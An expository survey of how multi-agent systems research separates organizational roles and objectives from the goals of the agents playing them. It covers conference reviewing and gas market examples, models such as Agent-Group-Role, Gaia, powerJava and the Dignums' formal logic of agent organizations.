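# Organizational roles in multi-agent systems: separating an organization's objectives from its agents' goals

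## What do "agent", "role" and "organization" mean here?

An agent is an entity that acts on its own decisions. In most of this literature the agent is a computer program, but the definition also fits a person or a company. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Engineers have used the idea to model supply chains, manage business processes and help allocate donated organs. An organization is a set of positions, with rules and relations among them, that someone sets up so that a group of agents will bring about some result. Each position is called a role.

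Many models in this field describe roles separately from the agents that fill them. An organization can then have objectives that its members do not hold, much as a company can plan to double its exports while most of its employees work to pay the rent.

### Agents

Programmers often build a software agent around beliefs, goals and plans. Beliefs are the program's data about its surroundings, and they may be out of date or false. A goal is a state of affairs that the program chooses its actions to reach, and a plan is a course of action for reaching it. For example, a program that reviews scientific papers might have the belief that a report is due on Friday, the goal that the report is in by then, and a plan to fetch the paper, analyse it, write the report and upload it. If the upload fails, the program can drop that plan and try another for the same goal. Saying that such a program "wants"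 something means that it has a goal in this sense, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

Theories of organization usually require much less of an agent than this. *Agent/Group/Roles* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) defines an agent as an active, communicating entity that plays roles within groups. It places no condition on the agent's internal design, so an agent may be as simple as an ant or as clever as a person. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) defines agents by their capabilities, meaning the facts about the world they can change. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) treats agents as black boxes, since outsiders may have built them and the organization's designer has no access to their workings. On this view, an agent's goals help explain what it does, but nobody who runs the organization can read them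 directly.

### Organizations, roles and norms

Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum (2005), in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, work through the example of an academic conference. They start from the statutes of the International Foundation for Multiagent Systems, a non-profit corporation that exists to promote science and technology and arranges seminars and conferences to do so. From the statutes, they extract objectives (here, to hold the conference), values (making no profit, sharing knowledge) and a context (the other organizations that influence this one).

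The designer then divides the objective among roles. A programme chair assigns the submitted papers, the members of a programme committee review them, and there are further roles for local organizers, session chairs, presenters and people who only attend. The definition of the committee member's role, put into plain words, looks like this:

| Part of the definition | Content for a programme committee member |
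|---|---|
| Objective | The paper has a review report |
| Sub-objectives | The reviewer has read the paper and written the report, and the organizers have received it |
| Rights | Access to the conference-management program |
| Norms | Must understand English; must review an assigned paper before the deadline; must promptly refuse a paper by a colleague |
| Type | External: agents from outside may apply |

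A norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition attached to a role or a group of roles. In the same example, nobody in the organizing group may submit a paper. Norms describe what ought to happen, but a reviewer can still miss the deadline, so the designer also has to define what counts as a violation and what sanction follows.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend that the designer stop dividing the work while each objective still leaves an agent several ways to reach it. If a role specifies every step, the agent that holds it becomes an ordinary program, with no freedom to react when circumstances change. The reviewer's role, for example, sets a report and a deadline but leaves the reviewer free to choose how to read.

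A role is a position that an agent holds, though programmers may take the word to mean a type or class of agent. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny (1999), in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, compare a role to an office, such as that of prime minister. Different people hold an office in turn, one person in a small firm may hold several, and a post such as salesman may have many holders at once. An office does nothing by itself. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues make the same point in computing terms. They describe agents as executable and roles as declarative, meaning that roles are descriptions that have effects only through the agents that take them up. Role enactment is the relation between an agent and a role it currently plays, and a role-enacting agent is an agent considered together with that role.

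"Organization" is ambiguous too. Ferber and colleagues distinguish the organizational structure, which persists when individuals enter or leave, from a concrete organization, which is that structure filled by particular agents. If the conference replaces its whole committee next year, the structure stays the same but the concrete organization changes. Purpose distinguishes both from a crowd. Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, write that agent organizations presuppose common goals that lie outside the objectives of any individual agent.

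Dignum and Dignum use the same criterion to distinguish organizations from electronic institutions, which are systems of rules for interaction. An auction is a fair example of an electronic institution. Bidders pursue their own objectives, the rules allow only certain moves, and nobody has to state an objective for the auction as a whole or assign parts of it to the bidders. A conference is different because somebody has to be responsible for getting the papers reviewed.

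### Open and closed systems

In a closed system, one designer, or one team with an agreed purpose, builds all the agents and decides which of them run. In an open system, agents built by outsiders can enter and leave while the system runs. In *COIN@AAMAS2015*, the proceedings of a workshop on open systems, Noriega and Sensoy (2015) add that the system and its participants might not know which agents will be active at a given time, and that the agents answer to different principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf they act.

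The designer of a closed system can write the organization's objective into every agent, so the distinction between role and agent is mostly a design convenience. In an open system, however, agents already have goals when they enter.

Many organizations mix the two. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues distinguish institutional roles, whose agents represent and operate the organization, from external roles, whose agents represent outside parties. The organization's designers usually build the institutional agents to comply. For instance, a conference could run its registration desk with its own software, while its reviewers come from universities and have their own employers, rivals and careers.

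### Three kinds of aim

People ordinarily use "goal" for three things that the conference example separates. An organizational objective is a state of affairs that the organization exists to bring about, described without mentioning any particular agent. For the conference, this is a good programme, which requires sound reviews on time. A role objective is the part of the organizational objective that one position is responsible for, such as a committee member's report on each assigned paper. An agent goal is what the agent wants for itself, whatever role it plays.

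Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues list the committee member among the conference's stakeholders, with the aim of assuring the quality of the programme. That aim fits the role, but real reviewers may also want the prestige of a committee seat, an early look at unpublished research, or as little work as possible. A program that reviews on behalf of a professor could inherit any of these aims from its owner.

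Changing one thing at a time shows the difference between an agent, a role and an organization. If Bob replaces Anne on the committee, the agent's goals change but the role's objective stays the same. If the conference replaces the committee with paid professional referees, the roles change but the conference still needs a good programme.

In the original example, Anne and Bob are reviewers for a conference that expects each reviewer to take five papers. Anne accepts the role as written, while Bob negotiates a limit of three papers. His agreement changes his own obligations to the conference but not the role's definition, so the next applicant still starts from five. The agreement also doesn't show why Bob wants fewer papers, since he may be lazy or may want to read three papers properly.

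Role objectives also differ from organizational objectives. The definition in the table requires a report but sets no standard for its quality, so every reviewer could meet it on time and the conference could still end up with a weak programme.

### Where the separation comes from

Early work on multi-agent systems was mostly agent-centred, meaning that designers specified individual agents and let the behaviour of the whole system emerge from their interactions. In 1998 Ferber and Gutknecht published the first version of the Agent-Group-Role model, which adds groups and roles to agents as basic concepts. In 1999 Wooldridge and colleagues published a method in which the designer analyses a system as a set of roles and then combines these into types of agent. They developed the method further in *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (2000). OperA, the model in Virginia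 Dignum's doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), describes the organization separately from its agents and links the two by contracts. Virginia and Frank Dignum then published a logic of organizations, first as a book chapter, *A Logic for Agent Organizations* (2009), and then in a thoroughly revised version in a journal in 2011. That paper went online as a preprint in 2018.

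### What "need not share" means

In their logic paper, Dignum and Dignum treat roles as first-class concepts, as they do agents. This means that the model represents roles directly, so a user can name a role, relate it to other things and change it on its own. Roles form one set and agents another, and a separate element records who plays what. A user can therefore state that a conference has a reviewer role that nobody currently fills. If the role were only a property of some agent, it would disappear when that agent left. Dignum and Dignum conclude that "agents do not necessarily share the objectives of the organization".

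In that sentence, failing to share an objective could mean at least three things, each of which causes different problems for an organization.

An agent may not know the organization's objective. A program that checks whether submissions keep to the page limit can do its job well without representing what a good conference programme is. Dignum and Dignum regard such ignorance as normal in organizations. In most cases, they say, only a few agents know the objectives, and those few may have no control over them. The organization then needs a way to pass objectives on to agents that can achieve them. Dignum and Dignum call this delegation, by which they mean putting another role in charge of an objective.

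A reviewer who joined for the prestige may understand exactly what the conference is for and still give that purpose no weight. Dignum and colleagues take such indifference to be usual, at least from the agent's side. In their view, agents care little about the objectives of the society, or even of the role, as long as playing the role gets them what they want. This can work well for both the agent and the society, but it works less well when the agent can get its reward without doing the part that matters, as when a reviewer can list the role on a curriculum vitae however hasty the report was.

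In the remaining case, an agent's goal is opposed to the organization's. For example, a reviewer might have a competing manuscript and want a rival's paper to fail whatever its merits. A sound review then works against the reviewer's goal, so the reviewer fails if the conference succeeds on that paper. Wooldridge and colleagues allowed that the best result for a system might be less than ideal for some of its components, but they stated that their method was not for systems with the possibility of "true conflict". Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues go further and include agents that break a norm when a private goal seems more profitable, even after counting the likely penalty. Such an agent may be indifferent to the conference rather than opposed to it.

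From the outside, these conditions can be hard to tell apart. A review may be late because the reviewer never learned why the deadline mattered, had better things to do, or wanted to hold up a competitor.

The Dignums' sentence is broad enough for all three, but their logic as it stands is narrower, because they assume that an agent playing a role will always attempt to fulfil that role's objectives. Their model can represent a reviewer who doesn't know or care what the conference is for but still attempts every assigned report, but not one who accepts the role and then neglects or sabotages the reviews. The Dignums acknowledge that real agents may choose differently, depending on their other commitments and preferences, and they leave agents with goals of their own to a later extension.

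## Why describe roles separately from the agents that play them?

*Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+ at the system and agent levels* (Hübner, 2009) points out that multi-agent systems have two seemingly contradictory properties: a global purpose and autonomous agents. A designer can reduce the conflict by making the agents less autonomous, or by giving up the purpose and accepting whatever behavior emerges. Describing roles separately from agents is a way to keep both, because the designer can write the system's purpose into the roles and leave the agents their own goals.

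Describing roles separately from agents takes extra work because somebody has to write the role definitions, keep them up to date and check whether the agents follow them. Researchers have given several reasons for doing this work, and some are much better than others.

### Agents that the designers have never seen

The most common reason is that the designers of an open system don't design the agents that join it. For example, a conference that accepts reviewing programs from any university can't design those programs, but it can describe a reviewer's duties before any programs arrive.

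*From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) argues for describing roles separately by showing what goes wrong otherwise. It criticizes the standards of FIPA, an association that publishes norms so that agents from different makers can work together. According to the paper, those standards assume that any agent can contact any other, that every agent offers its services to all the rest, and that each agent controls access to itself. Each agent's programmer then has to write the security checks, and a fraudulent agent can easily exploit a system with no general security. The standards also push agents towards a common language and very similar architectures, which makes it hard to admit an agent that works differently.

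Their alternative is to describe the "what" of an organization and leave out the "how". The description only sets limits and expectations for behaviour. It contains no code for agents to execute and doesn't mention beliefs, desires or goals. They compare taking up a role to plugging a component into a software framework.

This argument shows only that an open system needs a public description of acceptable behaviour that doesn't depend on how the agents work inside. A single list of rules for all participants could meet that need. Roles become useful when participants have to do different things, as they do at a conference.

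Roles also aren't enough by themselves. Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that design methods built around roles mostly suit closed systems with cooperative agents. Their criticism covers Gaia, a method that Jennings and Wooldridge had helped to design. In the paper's example of a conference, authors may not review their own papers. This ban doesn't fit well into the definition of either the author or the reviewer role, because the same person may properly write one paper and review another. The paper therefore adds organizational rules, which apply across roles. Such rules can also determine whether an unknown agent may enter and what position it gets.

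### Replacing a player, and planning before there is one

The description of a position can outlast the agent that holds it. This matters from minute to minute in the factory systems that Jennings (2000) describes, where each part on the production line and each machine has its own agent. A part's agent aims to reach the end of the line with the right operations done, while a machine's agent aims to process as much as possible, so the two negotiate. When several parts have to be joined, their agents form a team and keep an explicit record of which parts belong together. If a machine ruins one of the parts, the rest of the team negotiates to find a replacement. The team needs a record of the place that the lost part filled to know what to look for.

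An agent is easy to replace only when the role description contains everything the job needs. A reviewer who leaves halfway through may have half-formed opinions of four papers, a promise to the chair about a fifth that they haven't yet kept, and a good sense of what the conference usually accepts. If the role is only a fixed list of duties, the replacement gets none of this.

*The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2007) solves part of this problem by giving each role its own state, which can change while an agent holds the role. The reviewer's promise to the chair can then become part of the role, and the next reviewer takes it over. The reviewer's sense of what the conference accepts is still lost unless somebody writes it down.

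A separate description also covers positions that nobody holds yet. Boella and van der Torre mention an employer that sets the salary for an open position before knowing whom it will hire. Similarly, a conference chair can set the deadline and work out how many reviewers are needed before recruiting anyone. If the conference expects 100 papers, wants three reviews of each and assigns five papers to each reviewer, it needs 60 reviewers.

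However, assigning a duty to an empty post doesn't get the work done. If a reviewer's post is still vacant when the deadline passes, there are no reports, yet no reviewer has broken a norm. The organization can hold someone responsible only if it has also given an agent the duty of filling the post.

### The same structure with different players

Ferber and colleagues note that one organizational structure can be the basis of several concrete organizations. This makes it possible to compare different agents in the same structure, or the same agents in different structures. Suppose a conference runs the same reviewing procedure with two sets of programs, and one set writes much better reviews. The difference can't come from the procedure. The conference could also keep the programs and change the procedure, for example by adding a round in which reviewers read one another's reports. When the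 structure exists only as code scattered through the agents, a programmer can easily change both at once and not know which change mattered.

The results of such a comparison may not carry over to other players. An extra round might help careful reviewers correct their mistakes but tempt careless ones to copy the first report they see. Whether the extra round is an improvement would then depend on the reviewers. This is a serious limit for an open system, whose designer doesn't choose the players.

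### Predicting what the whole system will do

Jennings's main argument about organizations starts from two weaknesses of agent-based software. First, interactions are hard to predict, because each agent decides at run time whether it needs another agent, which one to approach and when, and the other agent may agree, refuse or bargain for something else. Second, predicting the behaviour of the whole system from its components is extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, because their interaction can produce results that can't be explained by looking at each component alone.

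For example, if reviewers choose their own papers, each might sensibly pick those closest to their specialty. A paper on a fashionable topic could then attract twenty reviewers while an unusual paper attracts none, although nobody intended to neglect it.

Designers can reduce the uncertainty by using protocols that they can analyse mathematically, fixing the organizational structure in advance or limiting how agents interact. Jennings accepts that these methods work but objects that they also limit what agents can do. Factories, for instance, usually plan the whole day centrally, but they rarely keep to the plan because machines fail and operations take longer than expected.

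Jennings proposes describing multi-agent systems at what he calls the social level. This builds on Allen Newell's "knowledge level", which describes a single agent by its goals and actions. It includes a law for predicting what the agent will do: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The social level describes a whole organization. The organization's components are the agents, the channels between them, their dependencies and their relationships, and its roles and rules determine how these fit together. Jennings hopes that engineers could then predict the behaviour of the whole organization without studying how each agent works.

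Role definitions alone are not enough to apply the law that is supposed to replace Newell's. Jennings calls this law organizational rationality, meaning the degree to which agents follow their roles and rules, and the circumstances in which they do so. He expects agents to sometimes break the rules deliberately. At the conference with 100 papers, the chair can predict from the role definitions that 300 reports will arrive by the deadline if every reviewer complies. If reviewers deliver only four reports in five, the chair should expect about 240. The chair can learn that rate only from the reviewers' behaviour, since it isn't in the role definition.

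So describing roles separately doesn't remove the need to know something about the agents. Jennings presents the social level as a preliminary proposal that would probably need revision, and Ferber and colleagues complain that he didn't develop the main features of organizations or their consequences for design. But a more modest version of the argument seems right. Role definitions state what should happen if everyone complies, and the chair can compare this with what does happen. The chair can then recognize sixty missing reports as a sign of a problem and see which positions they were due from.

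### Whose values are they?

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues criticize earlier design methods for not distinguishing roles from active agents. They consider the distinction important because it lets a designer separate an organization's values from those of individuals.

The conference in the example is non-profit on principle, but its treasurer may want to be rich. If a model contains only agents, the designer must either treat the non-profit principle as something the agents value, which may be false of the treasurer, or leave it out. With separate roles, the designer can attach a norm to the treasurer's position, such as a duty to pass any surplus to next year's conference, without assuming anything about what the treasurer values.

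An organization's values may simply be those of its founders rather than its own. Even so, the model needs somewhere to record what the founders wanted, because they needn't be the agents that fill the roles today.

The allocation of donated organs and tissue shows why it helps to write norms down explicitly. The participating hospitals and agencies have to follow national and international rules, which sometimes conflict and which change over time. If programmers have turned each rule into many small decisions in the code, all of those decisions are very hard to find when the law changes. An explicit norm is easier to find and to check against the law, though writing it down does not make agents follow it.

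### When the designer controls every agent

Several of these arguments are much weaker in a closed system, where the designer can build the organization's objective into the agents. Roles may then be useful for planning the system but unnecessary once it is running.

The method that Wooldridge and colleagues published in 1999 works in this way. They illustrate it with the role of a "coffee filler", which keeps a group of workers supplied with coffee. The definition includes permissions, such as reading whether the machine is empty, and two kinds of responsibility. One is a cycle of activities, written as

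`CoffeeFiller = (Fill . InformWorkers . CheckStock . AwaitEmpty)^ω`

Here the dot means "followed by" and ω means that the cycle repeats forever. The other responsibility is that the stock of coffee must never fall to zero.

In this method, roles need no direct counterpart in the finished program. The designer combines roles into agent types and might, for example, put the coffee filler and a purchaser of coffee beans into one type. The resulting program can do both jobs without recording that they were once separate roles.

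Keeping roles in the running system makes it more complex. In *Adding Organizations and Roles as Primitives to the JADE Framework*, Baldoni, Boella and colleagues do this for JADE, a widely used framework for programming agents in Java. Each organization in their system is a separate program, as is each role that an agent holds. An agent can't act on the organization directly, so it sends a message to its role, which carries out the action. The role may first have to request something from the agent and wait for the answer. If one team writes both the agent and the organization, an ordinary function call could often replace these messages.

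Starting with roles can also lead to a worse design. Zambonelli and colleagues warn that a list of roles implies a structure, because it determines who interacts with whom and who is in control. An engineer who copies the positions in a real office may also copy its hierarchy, even if the software would work better with another structure. They recommend choosing the structure first and deriving the roles from it.

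In a closed system, the argument for separation based on unknown outsiders doesn't apply, and the one based on values is weaker, although laws and policies still change. Replacement still matters because programmers write new versions of their agents and can test them against the role definition. But a design document is enough for that, and for comparing how one structure works with different agents. It is also enough for planning for vacant positions, provided that the structure stays fixed once the system starts.

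The argument about prediction holds up best. Zambonelli and colleagues describe a line for painting metal items, on which different agents control the spraying, the heat treatment and the cooling. The designers build all the agents to cooperate, so there is no conflict of interest, but every stage still has to handle items at the same speed. A sprayer that works as fast as it can may do its own job perfectly and overload the oven. Even with full control over every agent, the designers have to describe what the whole line requires. Zambonelli and colleagues express this requirement as a rule for the entire organization, because repeating it in every role would be clumsy.

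Developers of a closed system with a fixed structure therefore have good reason to separate roles from agents in the design, but much less reason to keep the roles at run time. The case for keeping them is stronger if agents change positions while the system is running, or if the owner later opens the system to outsiders.

### What rival models mean by "role"

Since the arguments call for different degrees of separation, it isn't surprising that researchers use the word "role" for quite different things.

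In role-based access control, a common technique in computer security, a role is little more than a label for a set of permissions. An administrator gives the role of programme chair access to all the reviews and assigns a user to that role. When the chair changes, the administrator assigns the role to someone else without changing its permissions. Such a role can exist without a player, but it has no objective, so it doesn't specify what the chair is supposed to do with the reviews. Some models of multi-agent systems add obligations to the permissions, which makes the role a label for a set of norms.

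In the Agent-Group-Role model, a role is a functional position in a group. An agent has to request the role, and the role exists only within that group. Ferber and colleagues state the connection in logic. If *plays(x, r, g)* means that agent *x* plays role *r* in group *g*, then

*plays(x, r, g) ⇒ member(x, g)*

Under one axiom, an agent belongs to any group in which it plays a role. Under another, two agents can communicate only if they share a group, so an agent's roles affect whom it can talk to. The model also has constraints between roles that apply regardless of which agents play them. For example, the delegate of a small group may automatically become a representative in a larger one.

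Ferber and colleagues keep goals out of the organizational level, which makes roles largely independent of agents but leaves little room for objectives. A designer using their model has to express a conference's aim indirectly, as expected behaviour. Gaia's roles contain more, since they include responsibilities, but they may not exist in the running system.

In ISLANDER, a tool for specifying electronic institutions, roles are very independent of the agents that play them, and a role is closer to an interface that visiting agents must use. A bidder can make only the moves that the auction's protocol provides for bidders. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues object that such protocols are so rigid that they leave agents no room for autonomous behaviour. Their criticism of Gaia is nearly the opposite, that it focuses on single agents and gives little support for their changing interactions. ISLANDER's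 rigidity may be an advantage in an auction, where bids out of turn help nobody, but it would suit reviewers badly because they need to use their judgment.

Other researchers, including Mehdi Dastani and colleagues, describe a role by goals and planning rules that the agent playing it adopts as its own. The description exists separately from the agent but takes effect inside it, where it may interact with goals the agent already had. This approach requires much more of the agent than Agent-Group-Role does, since the agent must have goals and plans of a suitable kind.

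### Roles that give their players powers

Boella and van der Torre begin with two lists of properties that other researchers had attributed to roles. Nine come from work on multi-agent systems and fifteen from object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from "objects" that combine data with operations on the data. Some of the properties are familiar, such as that an agent can play several roles and that different agents can play the same role. Two contradict each other, since one is that an object and its roles share an identity and the other is that they have different identities. The question of identity matters, for example, when an airline counts its passengers. If one woman flies twice, the airline has carried two passengers but only one person, so it has to count the passenger roles separately from the woman.

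Boella and van der Torre then argue for three properties that they think existing models handle badly. One, which they call definitional dependence, is that a role's definition is part of its institution's definition. Earlier writers had noted that there can be no student without a school, and Boella and van der Torre add that the converse also holds, since a school can't exist without the role of student. Likewise, a constitution that didn't define the office of president would define a different kind of state. On this view, a role is independent of its player but not of its organization, so reviewing for one conference and reviewing for another are different roles even if the duties are the same.

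Roles also give their players powers, which let an agent's actions change the institution, whereas rights only permit actions. When the director of a department signs an order, the department becomes committed to paying. Boella and van der Torre explain this with an idea from the philosopher John Searle, who analysed institutions through rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". The director's signature counts as a commitment because the institution has a rule that says so. The same order signed by someone without the role would not commit the department.

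Powers can also change roles. A director may take on a new responsibility, which changes the director's own role, or give an order, which creates an obligation for an employee. Models that describe roles only by permissions leave out such powers. At a conference, for example, a reviewer and the chair could send an author the same acceptance message, but only the chair's would mean that the conference had accepted the paper.

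Finally, a role can play another role. For example, an employee can be a project leader, and the person then leads the project as an employee. To allow this, Boella and van der Torre treat roles as a special kind of agent. The institution attributes goals and beliefs to the role. The goals represent its responsibilities, and the beliefs represent its expertise. The player is expected to act as if it had those goals and beliefs. The role isn't autonomous and can't do anything without a player.

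Ferber and colleagues' Agent-Group-Role model excludes goals and beliefs from the organizational level, whereas Boella and van der Torre use goals there. The two models disagree less than this suggests, because in both the organization specifies the behaviour it expects from an agent without describing the agent's internal workings. But using goals lets Boella and van der Torre represent a conflict between an agent and an organization, which the Agent-Group-Role model can't do directly.

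Their formal example has one agent *A*, one institution *O* and one role *B*, which *A* plays. This abstract example fits a reviewer with a grudge. Let *p* mean that a rival's paper has a review, and *x₂* be the action of submitting that review.

| | Motivation | Belief used in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent *A* | Wants *p* to be false | – |
| Institution *O* | Has the goal *p* | Doing *x₂* brings about *p* |
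| Role *B* | Has the goal that *x₂* is done | Doing *x₂* makes *s* true |

Each of the three ranks its own motivations highest, so the agent puts its wish for the paper to go unreviewed above the goals of the conference and the role. In the Dignums' logic, an agent that plays a role always attempts the role's objectives, so this reviewer couldn't exist.

The fact *s* in the table shows how a power works. It is an institutional fact, which exists only because the institution recognizes it. A further rule adds a new goal to role *B* whenever *s* is true. For instance, submitting the review might commit the reviewer to answering the author's questions. The new goal belongs to the role, so an agent that replaces the reviewer would take it over.

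The formal model also doesn't account for vacant roles. It links roles to players with a function, *PL : RO → A*, where *RO* is the set of roles and *A* is now the set of all agents, including institutions and roles. A function ordinarily gives a value for everything in its domain, so every role would always have a player, and the model could not represent the open position with a salary. A designer can easily fix this by leaving the function undefined for vacant roles.

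Boella and van der Torre limit their account to positions in institutions. They leave out roles such as age and gender, and the sociological view that people constantly negotiate their roles. Their account would need an addition, such as the contracts in OperA, to represent Bob's agreement to review three papers instead of five.

### Roles in running code

The language powerJava applies this theory to programming by extending Java so that a role is an object with its own data and operations. In an example by Baldoni, Boella and van der Torre, a university course offers a person the role of student (Boella, Goebel and colleagues, 2007, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Roles and Relationships*).

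The programmer first declares that a person can play the student role and that a student can take an exam. The code for the role goes inside the code for the course, as a Java inner class, so the role can use the course's private data and operations. When somebody joins the course, the program creates a student object that is linked to that person and that course and stores the student's number and mark.

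To take the exam, the person has to act as a student of a particular course. In powerJava this looks like

`((c.Student)p).giveExam(...)`

where `p` is the person and `c` is the course. The operation then calls the course's private procedure for marking exams, which the person couldn't call directly. This is a power in Boella and van der Torre's sense, because the role lets its player change something inside the institution. A person who takes two courses has two student objects and can have a different mark in each. If the role were just a set of operations that the person supports, the program would have no natural place for the second mark.

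The three programmers also point out a weakness in this design. A course has a role to play for the person too, such as sending announcements, and the code for that role is inside the code for the person. Different programmers may write the two pieces of code, which may then not work together. The three solve this by creating another object for the relationship of attending a course. This object contains unfinished versions of both roles and sets the parts that govern their interaction, while the course and the person each supply the rest. The rules of interaction are then outside both participants, like the organizational rules of Zambonelli and colleagues.

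An agent, unlike a Java object, may refuse to carry out an operation, so Baldoni and colleagues distinguished powers from requirements when they brought these roles to JADE. A power is an operation that the role must execute when its player invokes it. A requirement is an action that the role requests from its player. The player may refuse, but it then no longer complies with the role and loses it.

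They also require a role in a program to have its own state and behaviour, and to exist only while its organization exists. The abilities a role requires determine who may play it, so the programmer doesn't have to list the eligible agents in advance. An agent can hold several roles but acts in only one at a time. Since the player may run on a different platform from the organization, the two communicate by messages, and the player never gets direct access to the role's code or data.

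These conditions protect the organization's records from its members quite well, but they do less to get the work done. If a reviewer refuses to write a report, the reviewer loses the role and the conference still has no report. The conference may also lose a good reviewer who had a sound reason to refuse.

The models differ in whether the role is still there when the system runs, and in how much it leaves for the player to decide:

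| Model | What a role is | Is it present at run time? | What it leaves to the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | A label for permissions | Yes | What to do with the access |
| Agent-Group-Role | A position in a group | Yes | How to meet the group's expectations, and why |
| Gaia, first version | Responsibilities, permissions and protocols | Not necessarily | Little that is separate, since the designer builds the role into the agent |
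| ISLANDER | An interface with fixed moves | Yes, as rules for interaction | The choice among permitted moves |
| Internalized role | Goals and planning rules that the player takes on | Yes, inside the player | How to combine them with its own goals |
| Boella and van der Torre | A described agent with goals, beliefs and powers | Yes | Whether to act as the role requires |
| powerJava | An object inside an institution, linked to a player | Yes, once it has a player | When to use its powers |
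| JADE extension | A program with powers and requirements | Yes, once it has a player | Whether to meet a requirement or lose the role |

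## How does a formal logic connect agents to roles?

The Dignums' Logic for Agent Organizations (LAO) gives an exact meaning to statements such as "the shipper is in charge of transport" and "this agent, acting as shipper, is trying to get the gas delivered". A designer can then prove what follows from them, for example that an organization will stop working if it loses a particular role. The Dignums list twelve requirements for a realistic logic of organizations. LAO addresses the first eight and leaves out workflows, changes to the organization, limited resources and norms.

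The Dignums' main example is the Dutch gas market. Before liberalization, the state was a monopolist that directed three other parties. A trader bought gas from the producers, a shipper moved it under high pressure, and a local transport manager looked after capacity and flow. Liberalization removed the monopolist, and the Dignums use LAO to examine whether the other three could still supply gas.

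### Branching time

LAO describes the environment as a set of worlds. Each world specifies which relevant facts are true at one moment, such as whether the gas has reached the town. Transitions lead from each world to the worlds that could come next, and because there may be several, time branches like a tree. Each path through the tree is one possible course of events.

The Dignums build LAO on CTL*, an established logic of branching time. Two of its expressions do most of the work here, with φ standing for any statement:

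- *Xφ* means that φ is true in every world that could come next.
- *◊φ* means that every path from the present reaches a world where φ is true. The present world counts too.

The second expression is hard to satisfy, because "◊ the gas has arrived" is false if there is even one possible future in which the gas never arrives.

### Capability, ability, attempt and success

Each agent controls certain facts, meaning that it can change whether they are true. Several agents may control the same fact, which some rival logics rule out. Labels on the transitions show which agents influence them, and some transitions have no label, because things can change without any agent's help. The Dignums use these two ingredients to define four notions for an agent *a*:

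- **Capability**, *Cₐφ*: *a* controls facts that are enough to make φ true, and φ is false in at least one other world. The second condition means that no agent gets credit for bringing about something that is true anyway.
- **Ability**, *Gₐφ*: *a* has the capability for φ and influences at least one transition to a world where φ is true.
- **Attempt**, *Hₐφ*: *a* has the ability, and φ is true after every transition that *a* influences.
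- **Seeing to it that**, *Eₐφ*: *a* attempts φ and influences every transition out of the current world.

Suppose the shipper controls whether gas reaches the town, and the gas hasn't arrived yet. It has arrived in worlds 1 and 2 but not in worlds 3 and 4. The two worlds in each pair differ only in the price of gas, which the shipper doesn't control. The shipper has the capability for delivery in every row below, but the other notions depend on the transitions:

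| Worlds that could come next | Transitions the shipper influences | Ability | Attempt | Sees to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | No | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | To 1 and 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | To 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2 | To 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row the attempt can fail, since the market may move to world 3 or 4 without the shipper's influence. In the last row it can't fail, but success still takes one step, so *Eₐφ* implies *Xφ* but not φ. A designer can write that the gas isn't there yet and that the shipper is seeing to it. Similar logics without time can't express this, because in them *Eₐφ* implies that φ is already true.

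LAO defines an attempt as a pattern of influence and results, regardless of what the agent intends. The Dignums defend this with the example of a university that lets a sociology lecturer teach nuclear physics. The lecturer may sincerely try, but from the university's point of view it isn't a serious attempt, because the lecturer obviously lacks the capability. Conversely, a shipper that opens a valve by accident attempts delivery if the gas arrives after every transition the shipper influences. Leaving things as they are can also count as an attempt.

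Two agents can attempt opposite results at the same time, as when a shipper tries to deliver the gas and a saboteur tries to stop it. In that case, they influence different transitions. But if one agent sees to it that φ, no other agent has the ability to bring about not-φ.

### The seven parts of an organization

LAO adds organizations to this picture. Each one has seven parts:

| Part | What it gives for each world | The gas market under the monopolist |
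|---|---|---|
| *As* | The member agents | *m*, *t*, *s* and *l* |
| *R* | The roles | Monopolist, trader, shipper, local transport manager |
| *rea* | Which agent plays which role | *m* is the monopolist, *t* the trader, *s* the shipper, *l* the manager |
| *≤* | Which roles can ask or order which others for results | The monopolist has authority over the other three |
| *D* | The facts the organization wants to be true | Gas is provided |
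| *Obj* | The facts each role is in charge of | Monopolist: gas is provided. Trader: gas is bought. Shipper: gas is transported. Manager: gas flows locally |
| *K* | What the organization knows | If gas is bought, transported and flowing locally, then gas is provided |

*Obj* connects objectives to roles without involving agents, and the model lists agents' capabilities separately. The enactment relation, *rea*, connects agents to roles. Any of the seven parts can differ from world to world, so agents can join, leave or change roles over time.

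Every role has authority over itself, and authority passes down a chain. If a director can give orders to a manager and the manager to a clerk, the director can give orders to the clerk. Organizational knowledge works like an error-free database that every member can read. The Dignums exclude negative statements from *D* and *Obj* to keep the logic simple. An objective such as "no leaks" must therefore be expressed as a positive fact, such as "the pipeline is sealed".

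### Agents acting in roles

The Dignums replace the agents' names on the transitions with pairs (*a*, *r*), meaning agent *a* in role *r*. If one company were both trader and shipper, its name alone wouldn't show which job it was doing, and if there were two shippers, the role alone wouldn't show which of them was acting. A pair can appear on a transition only if the agent plays that role at the time.

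Every action in LAO therefore belongs to some role. The Dignums mention that a special role without requirements could cover everything an agent does outside its organizational roles, but they don't pursue the idea.

An agent's capabilities now depend on its role as well. If *a* plays *r*, then

*cn(r) ⊆ c(a) ⊆ cr(a, r)*

where *cn(r)* is the set of facts that any player of the role must be able to control, *c(a)* is what the agent controls by itself, and *cr(a, r)* is what it controls while playing the role.

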